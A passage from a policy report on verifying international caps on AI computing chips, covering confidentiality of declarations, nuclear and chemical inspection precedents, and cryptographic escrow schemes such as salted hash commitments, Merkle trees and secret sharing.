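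In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule closer to a domestic compute declaration. Companies would have reported every quarter on large AI training runs and on computing clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second and networking faster than 300 gigabits per second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so a cluster would have needed roughly 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. Operator D would have reached it only if all its chips were in one cluster, and operator E would not have had to report any clusters.

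The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defense. Under section 705, officials may not publish information that a company submitted with a request for confidentiality, and an official who willfully does so can go to prison for up to a year. However, the president can lift this protection by deciding that withholding the information would be contrary to the interest of national defense.

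The bureau never got to test it. The proposal implemented an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, before the bureau issued a final rule. In this case, the change of policy ended the reporting requirement and did not expose the data.

### What firms will report, and to whom

These cases suggest that a promise of secrecy can help a government obtain data but is not enough to obtain all of it. In Europe, most eligible sites did not report despite a legal duty and a very broad secrecy clause. In 2021, the big chipmakers answered a voluntary request under a weaker promise, probably because Raimondo's warning made refusal risky. The comparison is rough because it sets a few large companies under political pressure against about 2,100 data centers, many of them small. Still, pressure to report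 seems to matter at least as much as the wording of the promise.

Companies were most reluctant to disclose information about their customers. TSMC withheld it from the Commerce Department, and colocation tenants were reluctant to share it even with their landlords. A government that needs the user field would probably do better to require the user to report it than to ask the operator to break a contract. It would also have to check the answers, because a secrecy clause does not prevent a firm from submitting a false return.

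None of these promises was designed to cover sending the data abroad. Article 5(5) requires a member state to keep the individual figures confidential, so it could not simply give a foreign verifier its list of sites and might first have to persuade the EU to change the regulation. Operators that had reported expecting only their own government and the Commission to see the figures would then have good reason to object. An agreement that depended on such a list would need its own confidentiality rules, and its parties would have to settle them before operators filed their first returns.

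## International custodians and the trust they require

An operator that objects to giving a rival government its site list might give it to an international body that promises to keep it secret. Such a custodian needs the power to receive detailed data, check them, report its conclusions, and refuse everyone else access to the details. If operator D declared that it had 100,000 H100-equivalents and planned to add another 60,000, the custodian could send inspectors to count the chips, tell the other parties that D's state was under its cap, and turn down any government that asked to see D's entry.

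A registry open to all parties can't withhold D's plan from any signatory, including any whose own firms compete with D. A passive vault can refuse everyone access but can't check what it holds, so D's return might sit there for ten years without anyone discovering that D really had 320,000.

An international body also has legal protection that a national agency lacks. Treaties usually make its archives inviolable, so a national court or parliament can't order it to release a file. That would block several of the ways D's plan could leave a government office, but the same immunity would make it hard for D to sue the custodian over a leak.

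### What the nuclear agency promises

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (IAEA, 1972) sets out the standard terms for states without nuclear weapons. The agency must take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" and may not pass on what it learns to any state, organization or person, except its Board of Governors, on which 35 member states sit, and staff who need the information for their work. It may publish summaries only if the Board and the states concerned agree. Rules from 1965, reprinted in IAEA (2026), also bind each staff member individually.

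The 1972 terms allow the agency to ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a state considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to study the drawings on the state's premises instead of taking copies to Vienna. A compute custodian could likewise keep chip counts at its headquarters and leave floor plans at the data center.

Inspectors compare a plant's books with what they find there, and the result is a figure for missing material:

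Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose D starts the year with 100,000 H100-equivalents, receives 60,000 and retires 5,000, and inspectors then count 152,000. That leaves 3,000 unaccounted for. In a nuclear plant, a small discrepancy is normal because uranium sticks to the pipes and every measurement has an error. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so D would have to explain the missing ones.

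The agency's secrecy also has a limit. If the Board finds that inspectors cannot rule out diversion, it can report the state to all members and to the UN Security Council. A custodian that accused a state of exceeding a compute cap would similarly have to show other governments some evidence, which might be D's entry.

### Managed access

The 1972 system focused on material that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons program partly on sites they had been visiting. The agency's Additional Protocol, adopted in 1997, therefore lets inspectors visit more places. A state can ask for managed access, which the UK government (2012) describes as a process for letting people without security clearance into sensitive areas under an agreed procedure. The host might cover equipment, switch off screens or choose the route.

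Under the protocol, a state can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, maintain safety, or stop weapons knowledge from spreading. It can't use managed access to prevent the agency from doing what is necessary to establish that a site has no undeclared nuclear activity. The preamble to Britain's version (UK government, 2024) says that the agency must keep the frequency and intensity of its work to the minimum consistent with stronger safeguards.

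A compute agreement would need a similar rule for suspected sites. If satellite images suggested that F, an undeclared operator, was running AI chips in a warehouse, the rule would let F hide its customers' names and turn off its monitors, but not keep inspectors away from the racks.

### How inspectors got into the centrifuge halls

Uranium enrichment plants were an especially difficult case. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A plant connects many centrifuges into cascades, and an owner who rearranged the piping could make weapons material instead of power-station fuel. Inspectors wanted to enter the cascade halls to check that this hadn't happened. The owners wanted to protect a valuable technology, and worried that an inspector who learned how to build a centrifuge might take the knowledge to a country that wanted a bomb.

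In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview series from the American national laboratory PNNL, an IAEA official recalls that the enrichment plant at Almelo in the Netherlands refused to let inspectors in. In his view, inspectors outside the plant couldn't assure anyone that it wasn't diverting uranium or enriching it too far.

*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) found that such disagreements delayed a standard approach for more than a decade. The project that resolved them began in November 1980, according to Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*. The project included the six states that had centrifuge technology (Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany) and the inspectorates of the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear community.

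In April 1981 the American side circulated a working paper on a planned plant in Ohio. *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981) narrowed 290 combinations of instruments, procedures and objectives to 10 example strategies. The options differed in who handled the instruments. Inspectors could carry radiation detectors into the hall themselves, or the plant's staff could carry sealed detectors while the inspectors waited outside.

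The second arrangement would have kept the machines completely out of sight, but the inspectors would have needed a way to confirm remotely where each detector was and whether the staff were using it correctly. Gordon and colleagues thought this approach was the most technologically difficult and possibly unworkable. An inspector who waited in the lobby while D's employees scanned its chips would have the same problem.

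The negotiations were bad-tempered even among allies. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands ran their enrichment business together, yet in the first year they struggled to agree on a joint position. Walker writes that by late 1981 the British and Germans feared the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors over Almelo.

The project concluded on February 4, 1983, that inspectors would make a limited number of unannounced visits to the cascade halls. *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards at centrifuge enrichment* lists two further terms. The same approach should apply to every state with the technology, so that no firm would have to admit inspectors while its foreign competitors kept them out. Inside the hall, inspectors would use a go/no-go test that checks only whether the enrichment is below 20 percent, the threshold for highly enriched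 uranium.

Britain and Norway later used a similar idea, the information barrier, in their research on dismantling warheads. The simplest form is a device that takes a measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and displays only a pass or a fail (UK government, 2010).

*Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) describes how the visits work. Inspectors typically make 4 to 14 a year and ask to be in the hall within two hours of giving notice. They look for new equipment or altered pipes, and wipe surfaces for traces of highly enriched uranium. They also compare the hall with reference photographs, which stay at the plant in an enclosure that the agency and the state have both sealed. They do not need to see the inside of a centrifuge. The rules also provide for gas samples from the cascade, but plants seldom allow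 them, so inspectors take samples elsewhere.

This compromise was possible because inspectors needed to see the pipes between the machines, while the owners mainly needed to hide what was inside the machines. A similar compromise is partly possible in a data center, where an inspector can count chips and read their model numbers without learning what they compute. But the chip count is itself a commercial secret. A centrifuge inspector can report that a plant is making only low-enriched uranium without telling its competitors anything useful, whereas an inspector who counts D's chips learns D's capacity. A compute custodian would therefore depend more on its staff's discretion than a centrifuge inspectorate does.

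Two hours' notice would probably be short enough to prevent a data center from hiding chips. To hide 20,000 chips, D would have to disconnect and remove about 278 72-chip racks, each weighing more than a ton. The number of visits could be a bigger problem. At the centrifuge rate, a state with 50 declared sites would receive between 200 and 700 visits a year, although inspectors could visit a random sample of sites instead.

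The participants agreed on these measures without settling a larger dispute over whether safeguards should cover undeclared activities. This is encouraging for a compute agreement because governments might likewise accept routine visits before they agree on how to search for hidden data centers.

The most damaging known leak of centrifuge technology came from a supplier's employee, not an inspector. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment business in the early 1970s and took designs home to Pakistan. Operators' own employees and suppliers could leak an inventory in the same way, however well the custodian protected it.

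### Chemical plants and shared declarations

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects ordinary chemical plants as well as weapons sites. Its treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, has a separate Confidentiality Annex. The annex's four parts, set out in acts.co.za's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, cover how the organization handles information, how its staff behave, how inspectors protect sensitive sites, and what happens after a breach.

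The organization classifies confidential material as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A state receives at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about its plants. The organization must store information in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant, as far as effective verification allows.

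A five-year secrecy agreement would suit chip inventories well. If data center hardware needs updating every three to five years, most of what an inspector remembered about D's chips would be out of date before the agreement ended, but customer relationships can last longer.

The rules on sharing would suit them much less. The annex entitles member states to the data they need to be confident that others are complying, including one another's initial and annual declarations. Members must keep confidential what they receive in confidence, but the organization has 193 members, so 192 foreign governments could read an entry for operator D. That may be tolerable for a chemical company with one plant among thousands, but if a state had only five operators, those governments would learn the structure of its whole industry.

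The annex also gives a company harmed by a breach little recourse. The director-general must investigate an alleged breach and can lift a staff member's immunity, but the organization is not liable for what its staff disclose.

The European Coal and Steel Community, which Harack and colleagues mention as an institution that dealt with its member states' core interests, gave firms more protection. Its 1951 treaty let the central authority demand information from coal and steel companies, including their investment plans, but required the authority to keep their business relations and costs secret. A company harmed by a breach could seek compensation in the Community's court. Operator D might be more willing to report its expansion plans to a custodian it could sue.

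### The banks' data hub

During the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors couldn't see how heavily the largest banks depended on one another. In 2013 they began sending data on these banks to a hub at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which central banks own. Only about 30 banks are important enough to threaten the world's financial system.

The banks report to their home supervisors, which pass the figures to the hub under a multilateral agreement. The hub checks the data and sends reports to the participating supervisors. Banks do not see each other's figures, so the arrangement avoids the risk of collusion that a published register would create. Supervisors have a reason to contribute because they get a view of foreign banks that they could not obtain alone.

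The hub is the closest match to the AI industry in the number of firms and the sensitivity of the data, but it has no inspectors. It relies on national supervisors, whose examiners already check the banks' books, and nobody suspects a government of hiding a very large bank. Rival states in a compute agreement would suspect each other of hiding data centers.

### The biological weapons protocol

Promises of confidentiality do not always persuade a government to accept a custodian. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 created no inspectorate. In 1995, its members began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations, visits and a new organization. Drafts included a confidentiality article requiring the organization to request only necessary data and to work as unintrusively as possible.

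The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. It said the draft would put national security and confidential business information at risk and would do little to expose cheating. The two objections reinforced each other, because a government that doubts that inspections will expose cheating has little reason to risk its secrets for them.

The second objection is weaker for declared AI chips. A fermenter can make a vaccine one month and a weapon the next, and an inspector may see no difference, but an inspector could tell 320,000 chips from 100,000. The objection would be stronger for undeclared data centers, which routine visits would not find.

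Industry's attitude also mattered. American chemical companies had helped negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention and supported it, while the pharmaceutical industry opposed routine visits under the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. A government that wants AI operators to accept inspections would benefit from involving them while the rules are still being written.

### How custodians fail

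Custodians often have to share sensitive findings with the governments that oversee them, and those governments can leak them. The IAEA's confidential reports on Iran regularly reach news agencies within hours of going to member states. A compute custodian could reduce this risk by giving its board only conclusions unless it found evidence of a violation.

Leaks can also help the state under inspection. In 2022, The Wall Street Journal reported that in the mid-2000s Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents about its suspected weapons work and circulated them among senior officials. A state that learned which of its data centers the custodian doubted could move chips out of them before a visit.

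Infiltration did the most damage to the UN commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s. The commission borrowed many of its experts from governments, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used its operations to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. That year the UN replaced it with a commission whose staff were paid by the UN. This makes inspectors less dependent on their governments, but it can't guarantee their loyalty to the UN.

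The IAEA's standard agreement requires the agency to get a state's consent before assigning an inspector there, and to propose someone else if the state objects. A similar rule for compute would let China keep an American it suspected of spying out of its data centers, and let the United States do the same with a Chinese inspector. But a state can also use the rule to exclude people for being good at their jobs. In 2023, Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. The agency can refer repeated refusals to its Board, but that takes time.

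Hackers have targeted both the IAEA and the OPCW. In 2012, a group stole contact details of experts from an old IAEA server. In April 2018, the Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers outside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network, and expelled them. Keeping sensitive documents at each site under two seals limits what a hacker can reach from outside. But a custodian needs at least the counts in one place to add them up. It could encrypt them and divide the decryption key among several bodies, so that someone who stole one part of the key could not read the counts.

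A custodian's most powerful members can put political pressure on it. In 2002, OPCW members removed the organization's director-general, José Bustani, before the end of his term at the urging of the United States. An international labor tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he didn't return to the job. The head of a compute custodian would have reason to fear similar treatment for reporting that a major funder had exceeded its cap.

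A state can also stop cooperating. Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program* reports that in December 2002 North Korea removed the IAEA's seals, interfered with its surveillance equipment and expelled its last two inspectors. Between the military attacks on Iran in 2025 and September 3 of that year, the agency received no accounting reports on the country's safeguarded facilities, according to IAEA (2025). It did inspect the Bushehr power plant twice in late August. In such a case, a custodian's list of chips would quickly go out of date, although the refusal itself would warn the other parties.

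Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a custodian is doing its job. When a member of the British Parliament asked for the agreement on inspecting the Sellafield nuclear site, the energy secretary replied that Euratom did not usually publish such arrangements (Hansard, 1986). A compute custodian could publish its inspection rules and the number of visits it made without revealing anyone's inventory.

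### A custodian for AI chips

| | IAEA | OPCW | Bank data hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see detailed entries | Staff who need them, and the Board if necessary | Staff and member states | Participating supervisors |
| Sends its own inspectors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Covers the largest powers | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Main drawback for a compute cap | Nuclear powers choose what to open | Too many governments see declarations | Relies on national supervisors |

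None of these bodies would be a ready model. The IAEA has the most useful methods for inspecting secret facilities, but its standard agreement does not bind the states with nuclear weapons. The United States, for example, gives the agency a list of eligible plants, and the agency may choose which of them to inspect. A compute cap would be worth little if the United States and China each picked the data centers that inspectors could visit.

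The most suitable design would probably combine bank-style reporting with IAEA-style inspections. Each government would collect returns from its few operators and send them to the custodian. Only the custodian's staff would see individual entries, and inspectors would visit sites under the centrifuge rules. Other governments would normally receive a statement that the state was within its cap.

Fast-changing inventories need more than a quarterly return. The IAEA's guide to enrichment plants describes a "mailbox" that could help. The operator enters each change soon after it happens, perhaps within a day, and cannot retract the entry. It then keeps the declared uranium cylinder in an agreed place for a set time, in case inspectors select it for checking. The IAEA explains that inspectors can combine this with random visits, so the operator has to make every entry accurate because it doesn't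 know which ones they will check.

If D received 2,000 GB300s on a Monday, it could enter them in the mailbox by Tuesday and leave the racks in a marked area until Thursday. A two-day delay would cost D up to $480,000 in lost rent, at the retail price of $5 per chip per hour. The cost would be much smaller if inspectors could count the chips during installation.

Existing proposals for AI agreements cover inspections in more detail than the question of who should run them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes data center inspections among ten ways to detect violations. It leaves the design of an international institution to future research, including what powers it would have, how it would make decisions and how states would share control. Harack and colleagues propose that the parties build a data center they have all verified,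 where a computer could process secret data without revealing it to anyone.

The United States and China might also inspect each other directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their missile treaties. This would avoid the delay of creating an institution and the risk that its other members would leak. But it would let Chinese officials count operator A's chips and American officials count those of its Chinese competitors, which the operators wanted a custodian to prevent.

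A neutral custodian would have to find inspectors who understood AI data centers but had no close ties to either country. Many people with that experience work for the operators, their suppliers or their customers, and would expect to return to the industry afterward. The custodian could require them to wait before returning, but it would have to pay them enough to accept that condition.

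## Sealing a declaration and opening it in stages

Rival governments may never agree on a custodian for a detailed declaration. The declaring state could instead keep the declaration at home and give the verifier a short string for detecting any later change to it. Under this arrangement, which arms control researchers call an escrow, the state fixes a complete declaration at the start and opens it part by part as the agreement proceeds.

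Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) give the fullest design in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, which they wrote with North Korea's nuclear sites in mind. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, trace the idea to 1990, when the American physicist Richard Garwin proposed something similar for NATO and Soviet forces in Europe.

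### Hashes, salts and commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a widely used American standard, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character in the file gives a completely different hash. Computing a hash is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to work backward from a SHA-256 hash to the file, or to find two files with the same hash.

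A commitment uses a hash to fix a piece of data without showing it. To commit to operator D's count of 100,000, the government publishes a hash of the count. When it later reveals the count, anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published hash. A good commitment is hiding, meaning nobody can learn the data from it before the government opens it, and binding, meaning the government can't open it as anything else.

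A hash of the bare count is binding but not hiding. There are only a million whole numbers from zero to 999,999, so a rival can hash each of them until one matches, which would take a laptop a few seconds at most. The remedy is a salt, a long random number that the government hashes together with the count:

commitment = H(salt ‖ count)

The symbol ‖ means joining two strings end to end. A 256-bit salt has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so a rival who suspects that the count is 100,000 can't test that guess without knowing the salt. The government keeps the salt secret until it opens the commitment.

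Every entry needs a new salt each time the state seals it. If D's entry had the same salt in two successive quarters, rivals could tell from the unchanged hash that D's count hadn't changed. Perry and Zhukov avoid storing thousands of salts by calculating them all from one secret key, but anyone who stole the key could test guesses against every entry the state had ever sealed.

Binding can also fail if a state prepares two declarations with the same hash and later opens whichever suits it. Finding such a pair for a 256-bit hash would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make. Older functions are weaker, and researchers have produced two different PDF documents with the same hash under SHA-1, a predecessor of SHA-256.

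Governments may also distrust each other's cryptographic standards. Perry and Zhukov designed their system for the United States and Russia, so it hashes every item with both an American function and a Russian one and joins the results. A state would have to break both functions to change an entry unnoticed. An American-Chinese version could pair SHA-256 with SM3, the Chinese standard. Joining the results protects binding but not hiding, because if either function leaked its input, the joined result would leak it too. Philippe and colleagues refer to more complex combinations that preserve both properties as long as one of the functions is sound.

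### Opening one site out of four

A Merkle tree lets a government commit to its whole declaration and then open one entry at a time, whereas a single hash of the declaration would require it to open everything at once.

Suppose D's 100,000 H100-equivalents are at four sites with 40,000, 30,000, 20,000 and 10,000. The government salts and hashes each entry separately. These four hashes, h₁ to h₄, are the leaves of the tree. It then joins them in pairs and hashes again:

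h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

The government publishes only the root. To open site 3, it gives inspectors the entry of 20,000, its salt, and the hashes h₄ and h₁₂. The inspectors calculate h₃ from the entry and the salt, combine it with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combine that with h₁₂. If the result matches the published root, the entry for site 3 was in the original declaration. The salts on the other three entries prevent the inspectors from learning anything about what those entries contain.

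The proof stays short as the declaration grows, because each doubling of the number of sites adds one hash. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a registry with a threshold near 1 megawatt, or about 1,000 H100s, would cover thousands to tens of thousands of data centers. A tree with 65,536 leaves could hold them, and the proof for one data center would need 16 hashes, or about 500 bytes.

The root has to be public and signed. A government that gave different roots to different parties, or sealed several versions of its declaration, could choose later which one to honor.

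Hash trees do not allow arithmetic on the sealed figures, but some other commitments can be added together without being opened.

### A leaf for every place on the map

In talks with North Korea, the United States wanted a complete list of nuclear sites at the outset. North Korea had reason to refuse, because the American military could use the list to choose bombing targets if the talks failed. Philippe and colleagues point out that North Korean diplomats could instead bring a piece of paper with a single 256-bit or 512-bit hash, which would commit them to the full list without revealing it.

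Their tree has a leaf for every place in the country, whether or not anything is there. They lay a grid over the map from 37.5 to 43.5 degrees north and from 124 to 131 degrees east, with a point at every minute of latitude and longitude. That gives 7 × 60 × 6 × 60 = 151,200 points, a little over a mile apart from north to south and a little under a mile from east to west. Writing a point's two coordinates in binary gives an 18-bit key, and each digit of the key gives the direction to take at a fork in the tree.

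They expect North Korea to have 100 to 200 sites to declare, so more than 99.8 percent of the leaves would commit it to the claim that there is nothing at that point. These empty leaves also need salts, because when the state opens a leaf it has to supply the neighboring leaf's hash, and inspectors would recognize the unsalted hash of an empty entry.

The entry for a real site consists of an outer message and an inner one. The outer message contains a random number from the state, another from the inspectors, the facility's type, coordinates and status, and a hash of the inner message. The inner message lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium at the site. The state can open the outer message early and the inner one just before an inspection. The inner message needs its own random salt, because a warhead count is even easier to guess than a chip count.

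The inspectors' random number and the root's publication date together show that the state sealed the entry after receiving the number and before the root was published. The state therefore cannot pass off an old seal as a new one, although it could still copy last year's figures into this year's entry.

For later periods, the state would sign each new commitment and include a hash of the previous signed one. This would link its declarations into a chain, so it couldn't disown an earlier commitment or quietly replace it.

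The proposal assumes a freeze, in which North Korea agrees not to move weapons between sites while satellites watch for traffic. Inspectors visit each site when North Korea opens the entry for that site, and they can tag what they find. Each visit that confirms an entry makes it more likely that the unopened entries are accurate too.

The map grid also helps show whether the declaration is complete. If the United States thought it had found a secret site, it would give North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea would have to prove whether it had included a site there. If it had, both sides could wait for a later inspection. If it had not, a special inspection would follow to establish that nothing prohibited was happening. Because each building has only one possible leaf in the grid, North Korea could not reply that the suspected building was one of the entries it had not opened yet, as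 it could with a tree that just listed the declared sites.

A government trying to map its rival's sites through challenges would rarely succeed by guessing. With 150 sites on the grid, a random challenge would find one about once in a thousand tries. A useful challenge needs outside evidence, so issuing one reveals some of what the challenger's intelligence services have discovered.

### Warheads and empty silos

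Glaser and Philippe (2017) proposed an earlier version for warheads in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*. States would seal the numbers, types and locations of their warheads before any treaty required it, and could open the records years later to show where a particular weapon had been. Inspections might also work without tags on the warheads, because the host would reveal selected entries and inspectors would compare them with what they found at the site.

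Early commitment would suit AI chips, which no agreement yet requires the United States or China to declare. Either government could publish a root now without telling the other how many chips it had. Negotiators could later compare this fixed record of 2026 with that year's chip sales. The record would be less useful if the two governments had counted chips by different rules.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has taken this further with a scheme that needs no treaty partner. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, Patton and Podvig (2025) imagine a state that promises to keep missiles in no more than 100 of its 300 silos. It publishes a list of all 300 silos and a separate list of salted hashes, one for each of the 200 empty silos. Every six months, a random number published by the University of Chile determines which two hashes the state opens. The state then shows that one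 of the two silos is empty, perhaps by leaving its cover open for commercial satellites to photograph.

Patton and Podvig calculate that this would disclose only 20 empty silos in ten years. But the state reveals two names each time, so the number could reach 40. The second name is meant to catch a state that lists the same silo twice. This check is weak, because if a state with only 100 empty silos listed each one twice, the draw would produce a matching pair only once in 199 times. A map grid wouldn't have this problem.

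The salts in the worked example are also too short for real use. They have ten digits, so a rival would have to try at most three trillion combinations of silo and salt, which a modern graphics card could test in minutes.

Perry and Zhukov designed their system to follow individual warheads. Whenever a warhead moved or went in for repair, the state would seal a new record linked to the previous one. Each field of the record would have its own leaf, so the state could open the location without opening the time. They calculate that 10,000 updates a day for 30 years would take up only about 22 gigabytes. Their colleagues demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023, which appears to be as close as any of these schemes has come to official use.

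### Adapting the escrow to data centers

North Korea's main secret is where its sites are, but data center locations are often public, and operators worry more about revealing their customers, chip counts and plans. A compute escrow should therefore give each field its own leaf, as in the warhead system.

A freeze would be hard to impose on an industry that constantly installs new chips, so the state would have to reseal its declaration regularly. If it sealed each delivery as it arrived, a rival that saw trucks at D's site on Monday and a new commitment on Tuesday could connect the two. Resealing every entry on the same day each quarter, with new salts, would prevent this.

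The National Academies' *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter of a 2005 report on monitoring warheads, provides a useful precedent for the order in which to open a declaration. It distinguishes four levels of detail: a national total, totals by type and status, inventories for each facility, and a list of individual weapons with serial numbers. It describes the facility level as necessary before inspections can begin. For the state with five operators, the stages might look like this.

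| Stage | What opens | To whom | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Root of the tree and national total | Everyone | The agreement takes effect |
| 1 | Site, operator and power of large data centers | Verifier | A fixed date |
| 2 | Chip model and count at selected sites | Inspectors | A random draw each quarter |
| 3 | Chip model and count at every site | Inspectors | A false entry, or a total close to the cap |
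| 4 | Users at disputed sites | A few named inspectors | A dispute over who controls the chips |

D's declared plans for new chips could stay sealed until the chips were running, when the plans would be of little use to rivals. The verifier could still compare past plans with what D had built and notice if D regularly understated its growth. But the verifier would get no advance warning of that growth, so an agreement that required advance warning would have to open the plans to inspectors sooner.

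The government can open an entry to inspectors without publishing it. It sends them the entry, its salt and the necessary hashes in private, and they check these against the public root. Because the national total is public, publishing the counts of four of the five operators would let anyone work out the fifth by subtraction, even while its entry was still sealed.

Partly opened records allow other inferences. In an example from Perry and Zhukov, an opened record shows that a warhead was under repair rather than in transit, so its previous record must list the same location. Similarly, an inspector who saw D's site power in one quarter and its chip model in the next could estimate the sealed chip count.

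Once an entry is opened, inspectors have to visit the data center and compare it with the entry. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) suggests the START nuclear treaties as a model for these visits. The visit should take place soon after the entry is opened, so that the operator has no time to move racks.

### What triggers the next stage

Philippe and colleagues expected openings to keep pace with diplomacy, with each side making small concessions in turn. For compute, the United States and China might each open ten entries, inspect the other's, and then open ten more. On this timetable, each country gains more access as the other cooperates, but neither can quickly check a suspicion.

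An agreement could let one government demand an opening when it suspects the other of cheating. Uppsala University (2026) warns that states have left such rights unused when the suspect had a powerful ally. Under its proposal for a global monitoring network, anomalies in computing data would trigger inspections automatically, so no government would have to make an accusation.

Automatic triggers would produce false alarms. Suppose a site's sealed count were opened whenever an outside estimate of its power was more than 1.4 times the declared figure. Given Epoch AI's margin of error, estimates for roughly 20 of 100 honestly declared sites would be off by more than that factor, and perhaps 10 of those would be too high. Those sites' counts would be opened because of errors in reading satellite images, though their operators might tolerate this if only inspectors saw the figures.

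An agreement also needs a way to end an investigation. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an agreement will quickly collapse if the verifier treats every technical fault as a deliberate violation. It proposes that the parties agree in advance on increasing levels of disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice.

In Perry and Zhukov's example of how this could start, a blizzard adds 24 hours to a Russian warhead's train journey, making it longer than the rules allow. Russia marks the record as an exception and opens the explanation immediately. If the United States doesn't accept it, a joint commission investigates. In a compute agreement, the exception might be 2,000 chips that an operator has bought but that are still in customs.

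### Who picks the sites

Choosing entries at random prevents both the declaring state and the verifier from abusing the order of opening, provided that the state publishes the root before the draw. The state would like to choose the order itself, perhaps starting with sites that everyone already knows about, but it would then leave any false entries until last. If 5 of its 100 entries were false, the first 95 inspections would succeed without detecting any of them. A verifier with a free choice could open the entries of greatest interest to its own companies.

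Suppose 5 of 100 entries are false and inspectors open and check 20 at random. They miss all five only if every false entry is among the 80 that stay sealed, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 68%

A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the false share, treats each of k draws as independent. It gives 64 percent here and is more accurate when there are very many records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a related proposal, in which a data center commits to all its incoming and outgoing traffic and an auditor later picks pieces to check. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

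With 100 sites, a 95 percent chance of detection would require opening 45 entries, almost half of what the escrow is supposed to protect. The verifier could instead draw 20 of the 100 at random each quarter. If the state kept the same five sites false, the chance of catching it within a year would be 99 percent, but by then inspectors would have seen about 59 different sites.

The chance also depends on how the state spreads its cheating. In the running example, it has to hide more than 200,000 H100-equivalents to exceed the cap. The table assumes that it hides 220,000 H100-equivalents of the newest Nvidia chips by understating some entries.

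| False entries | Hidden at each | Extra IT power at each | Chance that 20 openings catch one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220,000 | About 210 MW | 20% |
| 5 | 44,000 | About 42 MW | 68% |
| 20 | 11,000 | About 11 MW | 99% |

A state that put all the hidden chips at one site would probably escape the draw, but it would need more than 200 megawatts of extra power and cooling, which satellites could easily reveal. Spreading the chips over 20 sites would make the excess at each site hard to see from above, but the draw would almost certainly include one of them. Random opening is therefore most useful where satellite images are weakest, but it cannot detect a site that has no entry in the declaration.

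The two governments could take their random numbers from a public source such as the Chilean one, or they could generate their own using commitments. Each side secretly picks a number from 0 to 99 and commits to it. Both then open their numbers and add them, and the last two digits of the sum select a site. Neither side can steer the result, because each has fixed its number before seeing the other's. A side that had seen the other's number could still refuse to open its own, so the rules would have to penalize refusal. Cankaya and colleagues use coin-flip protocols for random numbers in their monitoring device because neither party would trust a chip supplied by the other.

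### Dividing a key among custodians

A commitment leaves the data with the declaring state, and only that state can open the commitment. The state could also encrypt the full declaration and hand over the encrypted file, so that others could open it without the state's help. It could divide the key among five custodians so that any three of them could recover it, but two could not.

Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published the standard method in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and three points determine a parabola. Take a small version in which any two of three custodians can open the file. The key is 6, and the state picks a random slope, 4. It works with remainders after division by 11:

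share(x) = 6 + 4x (mod 11)

Custodians 1, 2 and 3 receive the shares 10, 3 and 7. If custodians 1 and 2 combine theirs, they can calculate the slope (3 − 10 = −7, which is 4 in arithmetic modulo 11) and then the key (10 − 4 = 6). Custodian 1 alone learns nothing about the key, because every key from 0 to 10 fits its share with some slope. A real system would use numbers of about 256 bits, and one that required three of five custodians would use a parabola instead of a line.

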